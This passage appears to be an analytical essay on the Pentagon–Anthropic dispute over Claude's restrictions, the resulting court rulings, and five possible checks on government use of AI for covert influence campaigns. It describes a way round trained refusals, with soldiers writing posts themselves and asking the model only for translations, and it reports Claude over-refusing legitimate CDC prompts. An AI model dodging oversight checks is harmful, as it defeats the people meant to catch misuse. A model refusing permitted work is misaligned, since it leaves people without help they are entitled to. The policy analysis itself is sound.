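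American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

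Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI wasn't reliable enough to control them.

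On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential. He refused on 26 February.

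The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic argued that the designation legally applied only to work done directly under the department's contracts. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

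In a four-page memo, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and he accused the company of wanting to approve operations. He later traced this accusation to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic denied that it had ever asked for an approval role.

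Another complaint in the memo was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop this use, and Amodei had told the department that the company didn't object to it.

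Anthropic couldn't see what the department was doing, and when one of the company's executives asked, the department held the question against the company. This should worry anyone who hopes providers will monitor their government customers.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The law in that case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin struck down Hegseth's designation of the company under that law. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

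On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so that it doesn't work when needed. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The judges in the majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

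Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop subversion and deceit, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking the same label.

The department's supporters have a reasonable point about dependence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business but argues that the military can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This matters a great deal if Claude might stop working during a rescue mission, but much less if Claude won't write fake comments about vaccines, because an officer can write those himself or wait until the next day.

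On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish American companies for refusing its demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Krumins and Ligon also listed the case as ongoing that month in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it can't stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

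### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The department gave OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXSI) agreements similar to Anthropic's in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Built In reports that all three later agreed to lift "all guardrails" on their models for government users in unclassified settings. "Guardrails" could mean the usage rules, the models' trained refusals or both. If only the usage rules were lifted, the models may still refuse to invent a persona, such as a Filipino nurse, for a government unit.

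OpenAI announced another deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company had lost, so his opinion is weak evidence without the text of the contract.

None of these accounts mentions a clause on influence operations. But if the contracts allow any lawful use, that includes clandestine influence campaigns abroad, which American law lets the military run.

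### Did Anthropic give up its ban on disinformation?

During the dispute, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation?*, argued that Anthropic had quietly dropped an important ban on governments using Claude for disinformation and now named only two uses it would refuse. The writer, a European, feared that the US military might try to persuade Europeans to give up Greenland, and recalled the Philippine vaccine campaign.

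A critic replied that Anthropic's universal rules still banned false information and fake personas, and that, according to the support page, the ban on disinformation campaigns applied even to governments with exceptions. The critic also thought it unfair to assume that a company approves of everything its red lines don't forbid. The writer answered that the support page gave only an example of an exception, so Anthropic might have secretly agreed to others.

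Both had a point, because they were mostly talking about different contracts. Anthropic's existing terms applied its usage policy with some exceptions, so a banned use stayed banned unless the contract exempted it. The terms under negotiation would allow all lawful uses except two.

The critic has the better case on the existing terms. Anthropic said in 2024 that the ban on disinformation campaigns still applied, and nothing in the court papers shows that it later made an exception. The growth of the cyber exceptions justifies only some doubt.

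The evidence favours the writer on the proposed terms. In its complaint, Anthropic says it "substantially agreed" to all lawful uses except the two it refused, and Amodei publicly offered to keep Claude available on the "expansive terms" the company had proposed. On a plain reading, those terms would have let the military use Claude for a lawful covert campaign against a foreign public. But "substantially" may mean there were some smaller conditions, and the two sides never completed the deal. Claude might also have refused some requests even if the contract allowed them.

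The fairer criticism of Anthropic is that it was apparently willing to lose its contractual ban on covert influence abroad, but risked its whole relationship with the government over the other two bans. It would be wrong to say that it approved the use of Claude for disinformation. Anthropic defended the other two bans by citing Americans' civil liberties and the unreliability of autonomous weapons, and neither reason applies to a Filipino reading a fake post. Anthropic could settle most of the argument by stating whether the ban on disinformation campaigns applies in every government contract.

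### Five possible checks

Suppose a military unit has a valid contract and wants an assistant to write posts like those in the vaccine campaign. The table shows what five checks could catch.

| Check | What it could catch | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Published exceptions | A contract that permits covert campaigns | Works, since general terms needn't reveal any operation |
| Logs open to an inspector general | The requests themselves, usually afterwards | Works if inspectors have clearance and the system keeps full logs |
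| Notice to legislators | Programmes that officials describe honestly | Works in closed session, but members can't speak publicly |
| Refusals trained into the model | Requests that are plainly deceptive | Works without any link to the provider |
| Outside audit | Use that breaks the contract | Needs cleared auditors and the customer's consent |

#### Publishing the exceptions

This is the easiest check to put in place, and most of the others depend on it. An inspector who found the vaccine posts in the logs could report a breach only if the contract, the law or the department's own rules prohibited them. The public could also judge the provider's claims without needing a lawsuit to reveal the details.

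The Pentagon already publishes its doctrine on psychological operations, and disclosing whether a contract allows fake personas reveals very little, though governments may object that publication would help their enemies. If even a customer's name is secret, the provider could publish the exceptions without the name.

#### Logs and an inspector general

Claude's military version already scores prompts for risk, so the department has at least part of what an inspector would need. It isn't clear whether the scores detect deception or whether the system also keeps the prompts. If it keeps them, the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, could review a sample of the high-scoring prompts every few months.

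Inspectors general are only as independent as the president allows. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. Inspectors may also check the wrong thing, as the Pentagon's auditors did when they criticised a contractor for hiding its fake accounts badly. An inspector should therefore have written instructions to check whether an operation's messages were true and who they were meant for.

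#### Notice to legislators

Legislators can cut off money and call officials to testify, which no provider can do, but they depend on what officials tell them. The law behind the designation that Lin struck down allows the Secretary to act only if milder measures aren't reasonably available, and requires him to explain his reasons to Congress. Hegseth wrote to the committees, but his letters didn't describe what milder measures the department had considered.

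A notice about an influence programme could contain just as little detail. "Messaging to counter Chinese influence in Southeast Asia" would have accurately described the vaccine campaign. To be useful, the notice would have to include sample messages and specify whether they hide their source. Even then, legislators might not object, since Congress had already authorised this kind of work.

#### Refusals that stay in the model

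A trained refusal is the only one of the five checks that works at the moment of the request without anyone watching. The military's models don't change after delivery, so a commander can't have a refusal removed from a model already in use. But the department tests each new model before approving it and could reject one that refused too much.

Refusals also hinder honest work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. Anthropic has gone further for military customers, making Claude less likely to refuse work on classified documents, military operations and threat analysis.

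The appeals court's ruling adds a legal risk. If training a model can count as "manipulating" it, the department might argue that a provider becomes a supply chain risk by training its model to refuse to write covert propaganda. The majority didn't decide this. They were concerned about models that fail without warning during important operations, so a provider would be in a stronger position if it told the department in advance exactly what its model won't do. The list should be short. It should include fake civilians and false medical claims, but probably not a misleading radio message to enemy soldiers.

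#### Outside audit

An auditor could compare a sample of real use with the contract. Secrecy makes this difficult but not impossible. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and outside cloud companies already help test new models before the military uses them. The auditor would report whether the customer had kept to the terms, without revealing details of operations.

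The bigger problem is getting the customer to agree to audits. A department that saw one executive's question as a sign of hostility is unlikely to do so. Congress could require audits in every large AI contract, which would also stop the department from choosing the supplier that asks the fewest questions.

Training the assistant to refuse would have been the most useful check on the vaccine posts, since it could have recognised both the fake Filipino personas and the false claim about pork. Logs would have been the best backup, because soldiers could have avoided a refusal by writing the posts themselves and asking the model only for translations. But an inspector reading the logs would have needed a published ban to enforce.

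### Should every government get the same terms?

Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects Americans. One commenter in the LessWrong thread called it "pretty awful" from a foreigner's point of view, arguing that a company that hopes to benefit humanity shouldn't favour the people of its home country. The same complaint applies to a contract that allows covert influence everywhere except the United States.

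A provider with customers around the world will often have some on both sides of an influence campaign. If it let the United States use fake personas to change Danish opinion about Greenland, Denmark could reasonably ask for the same help with American opinion. A provider that agreed to both would be deceiving its own customers in both countries. If it agreed only to the first, it would be siding with the United States against an ally, and other governments would have good reason to buy their AI elsewhere.

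Supporters of position two could try to avoid this by allowing allies to run covert campaigns only against hostile states. That would protect the Danes but not the Filipinos, who live in a country allied with the United States and were the audience for a campaign against China. A provider would have to limit the exemption by audience as well as by target, which is hard to do online. Partnership with the United States is also a poor predictor of a government's conduct, as the Emirati officials' ghost-written UN testimony shows.

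The ban on covert campaigns aimed at civilians should therefore be the same for every government. Exceptions for other work can reasonably differ by country, since analysing foreign intelligence is less dangerous where courts and inspectors can punish abuse. But the provider should base those exceptions on whether these institutions work, not on whether the country is an American ally. Some non-aligned democracies would qualify for more exceptions than some American allies. The United States would have to meet the same test, which would be harder if its inspectors could lose their jobs for finding abuse.
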